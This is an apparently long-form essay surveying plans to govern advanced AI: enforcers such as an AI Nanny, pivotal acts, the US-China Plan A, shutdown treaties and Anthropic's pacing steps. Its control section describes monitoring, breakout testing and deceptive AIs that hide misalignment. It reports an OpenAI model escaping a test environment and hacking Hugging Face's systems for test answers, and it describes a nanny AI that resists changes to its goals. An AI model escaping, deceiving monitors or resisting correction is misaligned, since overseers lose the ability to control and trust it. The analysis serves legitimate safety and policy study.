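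Goertzel's AI Nanny is designed to be a standing enforcer. The encyclopedia entry *Nanny AI* lists versions that rule for a fixed term, permanently, or until certain conditions hold. A fixed term leaves the least to the machine's judgement, while conditions require someone to decide whether they hold. The abstract of *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* mentions a delay until humanity better understands how to bring about a good transition to superintelligence. If the nanny judges when that condition is met, it can extend its own rule for as long as it finds people unready.

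*The vulnerable world hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) considers dangerous technology in general. The hypothesis is that at some level of technology, civilisation will almost certainly be devastated unless it leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition", in which states have little ability to prevent crimes or to solve global problems together. For example, advances in home biology might let anybody with basic training kill millions. *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* explains that devastation here means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall in world GDP of more than half that lasts for over a decade. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true.

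If it is true, one possible response is for everyone to wear a "freedom tag". The device would send encrypted audio and video to a system that looks for signs of forbidden activity, and "freedom officers" would monitor it. *Total Surveillance may be necessary to save humanity*, a mailing-list post that relays a press account of the paper, gives a price of $140 per tag and a total of less than 1% of world GDP. Tags for eight billion people would cost about $1.1 trillion. The officers would cost extra, and if each could watch 1,000 people at a time, eight million would need to be on duty at any moment.

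A reader quoted in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a forum discussion of Bostrom's draft, took this as an extreme hypothetical and thought he should reconsider the passage before publication. Bostrom does not offer it as a plan. He argues that protection from devastation is a reason for surveillance and global governance, and that the strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. He also discusses their dangers, including totalitarian rule. For AI, watching everyone would make sense only if a few people with ordinary computers could build something catastrophic. As long as building it requires a large data centre, inspectors can monitor data centres instead.

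In human-run inspection, governments agree on which AI projects to forbid and send people to check for them. AI systems might help by analysing records or satellite images, but they wouldn't decide which projects to forbid, and they wouldn't shut any down.

The table gives my rough placement of these four enforcers.

| Enforcer | Strength | Duration | Discretion over goals | Revocability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
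| One-off destruction of AI chips | Very high, since it has to defeat every owner at once | Days or weeks, with effects that last until factories replace the chips | Low, if the order names the targets | Nobody can undo the act, but the AI keeps no power afterwards |
| Goertzel's AI Nanny | Very high, with worldwide surveillance and a robot force | Up to 200 years, or forever in one version | High, since it judges which technologies threaten its mission | Very low, since it resists changes to its goals |
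| Bostrom's surveillance system | High against individuals, lower against a state that refuses to join | Indefinite | Low for the software, high for the people who decide what to forbid | Possible on paper, but its controllers could use it against anyone who wants to end it |
| Human-run inspection | Moderate, and dependent on states to enforce closures | As long as governments renew it | Low for the AI, since governments set the rules | High, since governments can withdraw |

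The coherence objection is strong against the nanny, which would be powerful, long-lasting and hard to revoke, with wide discretion, but it is weak against inspection. The surveillance system is an awkward case for both sides because it would give somebody lasting power over the whole world without any superintelligence, and the danger would come from the people in charge.

The critic can fairly reply that if an enforcer is easy to switch off, reckless people can switch it off too. Governments that can leave an inspection agreement whenever they like may do so as soon as they think they could win a race. Revoking the arrangement therefore has to be hard for any one party but possible for a large group. For example, seven governments might each hold a key, with five keys needed to end the arrangement. This would reduce the problem, but five governments could still make a bad choice, and one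 of the seven could still cheat.

Several warning signs would show that an enforcer was drifting towards sovereignty. Its operators might stop testing the off switch because a test would be too disruptive. They might renew its powers automatically, or let it revise its own definition of a dangerous project. It might also start acting against critics who have no AI project.

### Critch's case against planning a unilateral act

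Critch, an AI safety researcher, objects to this power being held by an AI company that plans to use its own AGI to shut down all the others by force. In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, he says force includes breaking into rivals' computers, sending tiny robots to destroy their hardware, running automated media campaigns to close them by legal means, and threatening to do such things.

Most of his argument is about the harm such a plan does long before anybody has AGI. The company needs staff who can tolerate a hostile attitude to the rest of the world, so other institutions stop trusting it. As it grows, its employees start to distrust each other too, because any new colleague might oppose the plan. If the company ever gets a powerful AI, there will be pressure to use it quickly, before competitors can defend themselves. Meanwhile, the competitors learn of the plan from former employees and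 have reason to fear for their property and even their physical safety, so they take more risks to build AGI first.

*Claim*, a forum post, models the race as a game between two equally capable developers. If racing ends in catastrophe, each gets −1, and if neither races, each gets 0. The post first considers a case in which whoever succeeds immediately controls all other AI development, so the world faces the risk of catastrophe only once. Suppose the risk is 60%, and that a developer values its own success at 1 and its rival's success at 0.5. Racing alone is worth 0.4 × 1 − 0.6 = −0.2, so neither wants to start. But once a rival is racing, joining is better than staying out, because joining gives an even chance of finishing first and is worth 0.4 × 0.75 − 0.6 = −0.3, while staying out is worth 0.4 × 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.4.

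Now suppose that the winner can't stop the other developer, who carries on and adds a separate 60% risk. If both race, the chance of avoiding catastrophe falls to 16%, and joining is worth 0.16 × 0.75 − 0.84 = −0.72, so a developer would do better to stay out. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show that a credible pivotal act makes a race both less deadly and more attractive to join, because only one developer gets to finish.

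Critch accepts that AGI could cause human extinction, and that somebody will probably build an unsafe one if the world lets every project continue. But he denies that the first company to succeed must therefore attack the rest. Before it reaches AGI, a company will probably develop other surprising capabilities, and it can show them to neutral, influential people who didn't believe in them. Those people can then help bring in regulation. He thinks humanity should develop devices that could disable the computers running an out-of-control AI in an emergency, but that AGI companies should not be the ones planning to destroy hardware.

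Critch's follow-up, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, proposes that many actors share the work. His example is an "AI immune system", in which the internet becomes far more secure and a network of devices can use electromagnetic pulses to shut down equipment that seems to be running rogue AI agents. This would be a pivotal act if one institution built the whole system, and a pivotal process if several states and companies each designed or installed a part. Critch doesn't predict that such a process would succeed, but he thinks it is safer and more practical than a pivotal act, partly because it could happen piece by piece. He agrees with Yudkowsky that no single AI can do the job while being too weak to be dangerous, and he sees this as a reason not to give the job to a single AI.

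Yudkowsky replied that the process seemed less frightening only because Critch had left it vague, without saying who would run the pulse devices, how they would monitor every computer in the world, or what they would do to a country that refused. This is a fair criticism of the example. A network that can disable any computer on Earth is very powerful no matter how many institutions paid for it, and if it comes under one command, the number of founders will not make it much safer.

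Other readers disagreed about whether the network could resist attack. One pointed out that people can already build systems that are extremely hard to hack, by running code only from read-only memory and having three separate computers check each other's results. Another answered that software for recognising rogue AI would have to take in complicated data and accept regular updates, so a superhuman hacker could probably find a way in. Both seem right, because the switch that cuts the power can be simple even though deciding when to use it is not. This favours leaving that decision to several independent groups of people.

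A more general reply to Critch is that his alternative depends on institutions that may not act. One reader observed that most people who favour a pivotal act expect outsiders to ignore the danger, and that "humanity should do X" is not a plan for persuading them. Another reader described a trade-off in which a group with less technical ability needs more political ability, and vice versa. At the extremes, somebody who could build an aligned superintelligence in a basement would need no political support, and a world dictator would need no special technology, but realistic plans need some of both.

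Bensinger's objections were mostly about time and openness. He expected an AGI to destroy the world within a few years of the first group working out how to build one, unless somebody stopped it. He also expected careful projects to be slower than careless ones, and each additional partner or committee could slow them further. He argued that a company that refuses to attempt a pivotal act may make itself less dangerous without making the world safer. He compared this to a US regulator blocking COVID-19 tests early in the pandemic, which reduced the harm from bad tests but did much more harm by leaving people without tests.

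He also objected to treating the idea as shameful. Even people who see only a 10% chance that humanity will need a pivotal act should want others to think about it carefully in advance, since the alternative is to improvise. One of Critch's defenders gave planned pivotal acts a 2–5% chance of being the solution. Bensinger gave pivotal processes the same range and proposed that both sides discuss both options publicly.

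I find Critch more convincing about private companies and Bensinger more convincing about short deadlines. If a careful developer has a six-month lead and nobody has prepared, a process involving twenty governments will not finish in time. But governments can do much of the preparation years earlier, and a company can help them openly without frightening its competitors. A company that secretly plans a unilateral act gives up these advantages so that it can respond to an emergency that open preparation might have prevented.

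### What a broad order leaves to the AI

Whoever holds the power has to describe the task to the AI in words. In a discussion with Wei Dai, the AI researcher David Krueger imagined this instruction: "Give me the ability to shut-down unsafe AI projects for the foreseeable future." He added that the AI should do this while disrupting the existing world order as little as possible, and should interpret the whole instruction as its author intended.

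Wei Dai compared routes to a good outcome and rated a sovereign very hard to make safe but not very dependent on the people around it. He thought a system that carries out one pivotal task would be easier to make safe but would depend heavily on its users. They might suddenly have so much power, or be in such an unfamiliar situation, that their values give them no sensible guidance. They might also ask the AI for moral advice and get wrong but extremely persuasive arguments. Krueger had assumed that highly competent and careful people would be in charge. Wei Dai replied that this makes failure less likely, but the plan still depends on those people just as much.

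Krueger's order shows how much a short instruction can leave undecided:

- "Unsafe" needs a threshold. A project that is harmless this year may become dangerous next year because someone publishes a better algorithm. The AI also has to know whether the rule applies to its own operators.
- "Projects" might mean companies with data centres, or it might include two students with a promising idea. The broader reading requires far more surveillance.
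- "The foreseeable future" has no end date, so the task has no natural point at which the AI should stop.
- Minimal disruption to the existing order could mean respecting elections and new laws as they come. It could also mean preventing political change, since a new government might protect a project that the old one would have closed.

Telling the AI to interpret everything as the author intended doesn't settle these questions, because people don't have intentions about cases they have never considered. The AI would have to predict what the author would have decided, and Yudkowsky's barrels show that such predictions can fail in exactly the cases where human judgement matters most. A system that makes hundreds of these predictions over decades has considerable discretion over its goals, even though it was given what looks like a single task.

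Krueger included one useful limit by asking for the ability to shut projects down, which leaves each decision to a human instead of the AI. But this also gives the user a weapon against any computer system they choose to call unsafe. Wei Dai also asked what would happen next, when many governments would want control of an extremely powerful AI that obeys human commands and the unilateral act had already upset relations between them.

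A safer version would split the order into separate steps. A public body could set the threshold and revise it on fixed dates. The AI could have a month to list the sites that seem to exceed it, with evidence for each, and inspectors could visit those sites before anyone closes them. This would be slower and miss some projects. It would also fail completely if the countries with the largest data centres refused to let the inspectors in.

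## Stabilising by international agreement

Inspectors can stabilise the situation only if the United States and China let them in, since these two countries have most of the world's large AI data centres. Several groups have therefore drafted plans that start with a deal between the two governments. The most detailed is Plan A, which the AI Futures Project, a US research non-profit, released in July 2026. It would slow AI development for several years and then pause it once AI systems match the best human experts. Other plans would stop development much sooner, largely on the grounds that systems at that level would already be too dangerous.

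The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) presents Plan A as a story that runs from 2027 to 2040. Its six authors include Thomas Larsen, who led the work, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who directs the organisation. They recommend the policies in the story but do not expect governments to adopt them. The story is their attempt to predict what would happen if governments did. They chose this format because they think most AI policy proposals prove unworkable when somebody tries to write a plausible story in which they succeed. According to the project's launch post, superintelligence arrives in 2040 in the story, but would have arrived in 2030 without the deal between the two governments.

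### Counting the chips

In the scenario, the US proposes the deal in 2029, and China accepts. Neither trusts the other, so the deal has to be worth keeping even for a government that expects its rival to cheat. *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), by Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, describes how this would work. The two countries take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, locate all existing ones, and move nearly all of those into data centres that both sides can audit. Controlling new chips is the easy part, because only a few companies design them and only a few factories can make them.

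In *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), finding the existing chips takes most of the first year. Companies that have bought more than 10,000 H100-equivalents (a unit of AI computing power based on Nvidia's H100 chip) declare them first. By the end of the year, the count covers every company with more than 0.001% of the world's total, or about 2,800 H100-equivalents. Analysts from many countries compare declared purchases with declared sales. About 1% of sales can't be traced, mainly because smugglers kept no record of their customers. Investigators find half of these chips with satellite images, and both governments offer cash and amnesty to anyone who reports the rest.

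Those figures imply a world total of about 280 million H100-equivalents, so the last half a percent would still be about 1.4 million. That is a lot of hardware, but by the paper's calculation, a covert project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage from what it could hide.

Both countries also stop all new training for about six months. Existing models remain available to customers while technicians fit the data centres with devices that would reveal a new training run. Most other countries in the story join by the end of the year, in a group called the Consortium. It has no global regulator. Each government regulates its own companies, and the others check the results.

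### Public research and a shared ceiling

Training resumes in 2030. Existing companies still do it, but under a capability ceiling that the US and China raise at the same time and by the same amount. The companies publish almost everything about how they train their models. Anybody can read the code and experimental results, or buy time in the research data centres to run experiments. Customer conversations and the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) stay private.

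Publication is supposed to remove much of the motive for racing, because a company can't profit for long from a discovery that its competitors see immediately. Publishing also makes it harder to train a model with a hidden loyalty to its maker, and it lets dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. But covert projects can read the published research too. The proposal includes a guess that about 67% of algorithmic progress would leak under full publication, compared with 47% if auditors released only redacted reports and 14% if researchers had to stay inside a sealed site. The proposal accepts the extra leakage because it treats badly informed regulators as a bigger worry than covert projects.

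The research data centres limit outgoing data to about one megabyte per second to protect the weights. Alexander says that stealing a model over the network would take decades. But one terabyte takes about 12 days at that speed, so his claim holds only if the weights fill hundreds of terabytes or other traffic leaves a thief very little bandwidth. Every outgoing byte also goes into a public log, which may be the better protection.

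The plan is vaguer about who settles disagreements over the ceiling. In one episode set in 2031, a Chinese company makes progress on continual learning, which would let an AI pick up new skills on the job. This would be worth a lot of money, but it would undermine safety cases that rely on testing a model before release. Researchers worldwide notice the result and start arguing about it. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique on the forum GreaterWrong, objects that the plan has no procedure for resolving such a conflict. This seems like a serious omission, because governments would face cases like this every few months, and each one would give some party a reason to leave the agreement.

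The deal also has to cover much more than AI training. If AI let the US economy grow by 150% a year and China's by 100%, after ten years the US would have grown about nine times as much as China, which could start a new arms race. Plan A therefore also limits growth to roughly one doubling a year, and confines the fastest AI-driven industry to special zones that all parties monitor. Hamamoto reports that James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a US think tank, seriously doubts that an economy could grow by even 50% in a year, as it does in the story in 2032. If he is right, these limits would matter less, but there would also be less new wealth to keep everyone satisfied.

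Finally, the plan proposes a way to undo the progress if the deal collapses. In 80,000 Hours' podcast interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), Kokotajlo explains that computing power keeps accumulating during a slowdown, so a race that resumed later would go even faster. In the story, the world has 60 billion H100-equivalents by 2034, about 200 times the total in the first count. The proposed safeguard is "mutually assured compute destruction", in which China builds its new data centres in Canada and the US builds its own in Mongolia, where the rival could easily seize them. If either country starts racing, both expect to lose their new hardware. The rival could also hold a kill switch for each site.

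Destroying data centres in Canada or Mongolia would probably kill fewer people than bombing Shanghai or Virginia, but it would not erase an algorithm that everyone has already read. By 2035 in the story, AIs and robots do about 85% of all work, measured by economic value, so either government would wreck its own economy by starting an exchange of strikes. That makes the threat a strong deterrent against cheating, but it also gives a government a reason to tolerate small violations.

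### The pause at the level of top experts

In 2035, AI equals or surpasses the best human experts in every field, and the Consortium stops raising the limit on AI capabilities. Alexander describes about ten years of alignment work from this point, but in the story people start handing control to AIs after about five, in 2040. Under the plan, the pause can continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved.

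Because the AIs that do this work may be misaligned, the plan relies at first on control, which means preventing an AI from doing serious harm even if it tries to. The AIs run inside guarded data centres, where models from other companies and countries watch them and report anything suspicious to people. Security teams keep testing the defences by trying to break out, with help from AIs that play the part of a traitor. Researchers also build some misaligned AIs on purpose, under especially tight restrictions, to learn how such systems behave. If an AI does make progress towards escaping, the operators are prepared to bargain with it.

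Control only has to last until researchers can produce expert-level AIs that are honest enough to do alignment research without faking it. Kokotajlo imagines a billion of them thinking at 100 times human speed, or 100 billion years of thought per calendar year. He thinks they could plausibly solve alignment in a few years, whereas human researchers alone would probably need more than a decade. Ideally they would replace today's models with a design whose safety people can prove.

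The step from control to trust seems the most fragile. Kokotajlo himself warns that an AI that knows it is misaligned may hide this by behaving well until it no longer has to. In 2026 an OpenAI model escaped from a test environment by using previously unknown software flaws, then broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, to look for the answers to its test. That model was well below top-expert level in most fields, and its operators caught it. A more capable one might cheat on alignment research in ways that nobody can check.

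Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if governments carry out Plan A. In the written comparison of the plans, the authors' individual estimates of the chance of avoiding an AI takeover under Plan A range from 70% to 81%, which leaves a risk of 19% to 30%. Some of the difference from Kokotajlo's figure may be a matter of definition, since an AI could take power without killing everyone. Eli Lifland, who wrote the comparison, gives Plan A a 72% chance of avoiding takeover and a 42% chance of a great future, compared with 25% and 10% for an all-out race. He has little confidence in the exact numbers but is confident that Plan A is much better than racing.

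### Would the two governments sign?

When the interview came out in the summer of 2026, the authors put the chance of something like Plan A at 5–20%. By early October, according to Hamamoto, their estimates were 3–15%. All five authors who gave figures considered an all-out race the most likely outcome, at 25–50%.

In the story, China signs partly because it shares American fears about unrest and rogue AI, and partly because it is losing and would gain from an enforced tie. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) argues that China will reject any deal that keeps it permanently in second place. Plan A only partly meets this condition. Chinese and American models would be equally capable, but the US would get 35% of the world's computing power and robots, China 20%, and everyone else 45%. If AIs do most of the work, the number of AIs a country can run matters about as much as how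 capable they are.

The US might be the harder party to persuade. In shorter stories by the same authors, the US sabotages Chinese AI, spends a few months of its lead on safety, or races. Talks fail in these stories because the US won't let Chinese inspectors check American data centres. Current politics don't look promising for a large deal either. Campbell (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, considers a sweeping agreement to slow AI unlikely, but sees a possible opening for narrower cooperation on the most dangerous risks.

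A reader of the launch post pointed out that the plan also depends on leaders believing by 2028 that superintelligence is coming and that any AI policy has to take China into account. The reader doubted that such leaders would leave AI in private hands. In the sabotage story, the president does end up controlling a single project that merges the major US companies' staff, chips and algorithms, but under Plan A the companies keep developing AI themselves. Nationalisation wouldn't rule out a deal, but it would undo the plan's attempt to spread AI among many competitors.

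The authors have since become more open to starting with US regulation. Kokotajlo now thinks the US should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same. He expects this to slow China as well, because Chinese developers rely heavily on American progress. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that companies regularly report how much computing power they spend on customers, safety and making AI more capable, and that outside auditors verify the reports. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) would add a limit on the share that goes to capability research. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. They don't expect a year to be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and would use the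 time to set up either Plan A or a full shutdown.

### Plans that stop earlier

The AI Futures Project also wrote a short story about Plan S, the shutdown option, in which a new US president declares that nobody should "build god" and China agrees. Governments track most AI chips, forbid large training runs and ban research into better algorithms. People can still use existing models, and about twice as much as before, because the chips that used to train new models now run existing ones. By the end of 2030 the agreement covers 99% of the world's AI computing power and every advanced chip factory. AI research becomes as taboo as human cloning, and progress falls to a tenth of its former speed or less.

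MIRI's researchers published a draft of such an agreement in November 2025. It would ban any training run using more than 10^24 operations, roughly a twentieth of what outsiders estimate OpenAI needed for GPT-4 in 2023. The limit for post-training, which adapts an already trained model, would be 10^23. Developers could do smaller runs, but any above 10^22 would need monitoring.

To verify this, governments would register every cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents and move the chips into monitored facilities. At realistic efficiency, 16 H100s take about 18 days to perform 10^22 operations and about five years to perform 10^24, so a group could not easily break the main limit with a cluster small enough to go unregistered. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory and check what registered chips are doing.

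The draft bans research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify. Chip records would be of little help in detecting this research, so governments would rely on whistleblowers, intelligence services and inspections of suspicious sites. Its authors admit that the agreement would create some risk of authoritarian abuse, give up useful AI and end the US lead in AI, but they think a race to superintelligence would be worse.

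*A Narrow Path*, which the campaign group ControlAI published in 2024, would first use national laws to prevent superintelligence for 20 years. Governments would forbid AIs that improve other AIs, AIs that can break out of their environment, and "unbounded" AIs, meaning those whose developers can't show in advance what the AI is unable to do. Companies would need a licence for the most powerful systems that remain legal. The second phase would create international institutions to keep these rules in force, including a safety commission, a tribunal and a joint research laboratory. In the last phase, scientists would learn to measure and predict intelligence well enough to build transformative AI that stays under human control. The 20 years are meant to allow time for this work, and the plan doesn't require anyone to build superintelligence afterwards.

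Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* proposes the loosest limits, 10^27 operations for training a model and 10^20 operations per second for running one. The training cap is a thousand times MIRI's. Chips that stop working unless their permission is regularly renewed could enforce the caps. Aguirre would also make developers of systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence liable for the harm they cause, even without proof of negligence, and executives could be personally liable. Companies that built narrower or less autonomous systems would face lighter rules. This would give firms a commercial reason to build tools, which a ban alone doesn't do.

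| Plan | What it stops | What bounded AI may still do | Who enforces it | How long it lasts | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | AI development above a shared ceiling, then all progress beyond top-expert level | Most jobs, including alignment research, under monitoring | National regulators, with the US and China inspecting each other | About ten years, or longer if alignment takes longer | Enough confidence in aligned AI, or a collapse of the deal |
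| Plan S | Large training runs and research into better algorithms | Whatever existing models can do | A coalition led by the US and China | Indefinitely, though Plan A's authors doubt it would survive much beyond a decade | A decision to resume, or a collapse of the deal |
| *A Narrow Path* | Superintelligence, self-improving AI, AI that can escape, and unbounded AI | Licensed work within known limits | National regulators, then international bodies | 20 years for the opening phase | A science of intelligence good enough to keep powerful AI under control |
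| MIRI researchers' draft | Training above 10^24 operations and research towards superintelligence | Existing uses, plus small new models | A coalition led by the US and China, with its own technical body | No fixed term | A judgement that development can safely go on |
| *Keep the Future Human* | Training above 10^27 operations, and AI that is highly autonomous, general and intelligent at once | Work as powerful tools that lack at least one of those properties | Governments, courts and controls built into chips | No fixed term | Proof that people can control such systems, and wide agreement to build them |

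### A shutdown that collapses, or experts that escape

Plan A is sympathetic to Plan S, and says it might even be better than its own proposal. Plan S is simpler, so well-meaning officials would have fewer chances to get it wrong. Plan A still prefers its own proposal because it expects a shutdown to break down eventually, plausibly within a decade or so. Researchers would have spent that time studying old models, so the race would resume with less progress on safety than under Plan A.

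Alexander supports the worry about collapse with examples from arms control. The START treaties between the US and Russia lasted for decades, but Russia suspended the last of them in 2023 and it expired in 2026. The nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. This record also counts against Plan A, whose deal has to survive the loss of most jobs and perhaps the fastest economic growth in history. Under a shutdown, governments would have to accept a world much like today's, which may be easier to keep stable for longer.

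The choice between a shutdown and Plan A depends heavily on how durable the deal is. Suppose that alignment takes 50 years without advanced AI and 10 years with it, and that using expert-level AI carries a one-off 20% risk of catastrophe. If the deal has a 7% chance of collapsing each year, a shutdown lasts long enough only about 3% of the time, while Plan A succeeds about 39% of the time. If the annual chance of collapse is 1%, the shutdown succeeds about 61% of the time and Plan A about 72%. At that same 1%, raising the risk from expert-level AI to 35% lowers Plan A's success rate to about 59%, slightly below the shutdown's. These numbers are only illustrative, and they treat every collapse as a complete failure, which is too harsh. But somebody who expects a durable deal and doubts that people can control expert-level AI has good reason to prefer a shutdown.

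MIRI's researchers have such doubts. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI with human-level generality would probably lead quickly to superintelligence, because nothing special happens at the human level. In the board game Go, AI had never beaten a human professional, but within about a year it never lost to even the strongest.

The history of Go shows how small a target human level is. It doesn't show that governments can't stop there, because nobody tried to in Go. AI abilities are also uneven, so if the pause begins only when AI has caught up with top experts in every field, AI will probably be far ahead of them in many. A system that has just matched the best diplomats might already be better than any human team at hacking, the skill that matters most for escaping from a data centre.

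A single human genius locked in a guarded building is not much of a threat, but a billion fast AI copies that can divide up work and perhaps coordinate in secret would be a much greater one, even if none were individually superhuman. Plan A would address this by having models from different developers watch each other. That monitoring helps only if the models don't have the same flaws, and full publication of training methods seems likely to make them more alike.

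Unless human researchers can solve alignment with today's models, or decide never to build superintelligence, a shutdown only postpones the question of whether to rely on more capable AI assistants. They would have more time to prepare for it if the shutdown held.

The two camps don't have to settle this before they act. Plan A begins with a complete halt to training, and both plans need the same chip records, inspections and monitoring devices. MIRI's researchers have separately urged governments to build an "off switch", meaning the ability to monitor and restrict AI development, even if they aren't yet ready to use it. After a year of inspections, governments would know much more about how many chips are missing and whether their rivals cooperate, and could choose between a slow restart and a longer halt. But companies with idle hardware might press for a restart before governments had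 made that choice carefully.

### Algorithms that escape chip controls

All these plans depend to some extent on chips, because chips are easier to find than ideas. Critics of Plan A object that somebody might discover an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. A few researchers could develop it in small experiments and publish it before any regulator understood it. Tens of thousands of groups might then be able to build superintelligence, and inspecting large data centres would achieve very little.

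The authors reply that Plan A does try to slow algorithmic progress. The Consortium steers companies towards improving their models with more computing power instead of new methods, because governments can switch off a data centre but can't withdraw a method once it is known. Publication also reduces the reward for new methods, since nobody can keep them secret. Some methods are hard to copy because, unlike a new model architecture, they don't fit in a short paper. Examples are huge libraries of training exercises and software tuned for particular chips. The authors admit that they don't try to stop the published algorithms from spreading.

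The argument about rewards is weaker than it looks, because many advances in the field came from people who gave their ideas away. Google researchers, for example, openly published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Scientists who seek recognition would still have that motive under Plan A, and their work would have more readers.

How much this matters depends on whether important discoveries require large experiments. If most new methods can only be shown to work at large scale, regulators will notice them in advance. If small experiments are enough, Plan A could make matters worse by putting expert-level AIs and all the latest research in one place. Alexander accepts part of the objection. He writes on Astral Codex Ten that once academic hardware is enough to train a dangerous AI, the two governments can no longer verify a deal without trusting each other. He expects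 Plan A to finish before then.

The objection is at least as strong against compute caps alone. If algorithms became a hundred times more efficient, a cluster of 16 H100s could do in 18 days what MIRI's draft assumes would take it five years. Yudkowsky expects this trend to defeat inspectors, and it is why the draft also restricts research. If the computing power needed for a dangerous AI normally fell tenfold every two years, it would fall by a factor of 10,000 in eight years. If a ban made research ten times slower, as in the Plan S story, the same fall would take 80 years.

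Another proposal is to shrink the supply of chips. Governments could dismantle advanced chip factories and the machines used in them, then watch for attempts to rebuild them, since new factories are much easier to detect than new ideas. However, a hidden stock of 100,000 chips that would hardly matter under Plan A could become the world's most powerful AI cluster once everyone else had given up their chips.

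## What companies and governments have adopted so far

By early December 2026, no government had adopted Plan A, a shutdown or any other plan that would end the acute risk period. Companies and governments had taken smaller steps. Anthropic had delayed a training run, six companies had made pledges to the White House, several had written rules for their own models, and members of the US Congress had made three serious proposals to regulate advanced AI. How much these steps help a two-stage plan depends mostly on whether anyone can enforce them, whether they also apply to rivals, and whether anyone has decided under what conditions they would end.

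### Anthropic's delay and waiting periods

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has made the most specific commitments. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) argues for improving AI models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. The sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), outlines possible US legislation and describes what Anthropic will do without waiting for a law.

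Amodei rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that the technology has large benefits, and that people can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He therefore aims to slow the continuous development of more capable AI, whereas a two-stage plan would pause it.

He most wants to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which each AI model builds its successor without any human taking part or understanding the result. He proposes a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days after a company trains a much more capable model, during which the company could not use that model to improve future ones. A government agency could make the wait much longer. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment for each new model that advances the frontier.

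A wait like this delays research by less than the length of the wait. Suppose a new model lets researchers work 20% faster than they can with the previous one. During a 60-day wait, researchers using the older model do work that would have taken 50 days with the new one, so the wait delays them by only 10 days. This delay recurs with every new model, and it is longer when the new model is a bigger improvement.

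Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the proposal with the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence (ASI) by 126 days, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The AI Futures Project published its own estimates in December. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, calculates that a 60 to 90 day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. These medians are highly uncertain, and they rest on the generous assumption that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to an AI model. Both analyses use the same forecasting model, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is right.

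Amodei had hoped that pacing might gain a year or two, but by these estimates his proposed wait would gain less. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is harsher about the 14 days. He compares the AI race to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After the first essay, he thought Amodei was offering to slow to about 50 km/h, but he now thinks 85 would have been more accurate.

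Anthropic has also delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first phase of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling this delay very substantial, because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Lifland estimates that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's research continues during the delay, and the later training run can use what the researchers learn.

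That estimate covers only timing. Anthropic wanted the six weeks mainly to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company is also moving more than 100 technical employees from capability work to safety projects. If this prevents the theft of the next model, it could be worth far more than three days.

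Outsiders can't easily check how much Anthropic is giving up. One reader of StanislavKrym's post suspected that the company had just finished a round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on later phases of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a trick.

A third reader, RogerDearnaley, explained why Anthropic doesn't stop on its own. Suppose a good outcome has an 80% chance if Anthropic develops AI quickly and a 60% chance if a less careful rival does. Anthropic would then make a good outcome less likely by stopping alone. This is a reasonable argument against a unilateral halt, but it doesn't apply to a halt that includes the rivals.

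Lifland wants the US to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then to try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the US would resume as slowly as it could without losing. He argues that making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than the US lead. Amodei's figures support this, since a country 6 to 12 months ahead can't safely wait ten years by itself.

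### Rules that companies write for their models

Several AI companies publish rules for how their models should behave. These documents help show whether a company expects people to stay in control permanently or only for now.

Of the documents adopted so far, Anthropic's constitution for Claude comes closest to one written for the first stage. During the current period of AI development, Claude should give very high priority to not undermining people's ability to oversee and correct AI. It may object, or refuse to take part in something it considers wrong, but it should not resist correction by lying, sabotage or escape. Anthropic expects to let its models do more on their own as trust in them grows. It considers giving AI systems high-stakes power that people could never take back a much bigger step, which calls for extreme caution. It wants to avoid that step for now where possible, and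 hopes wiser institutions will eventually work out how humans and AIs should live together.

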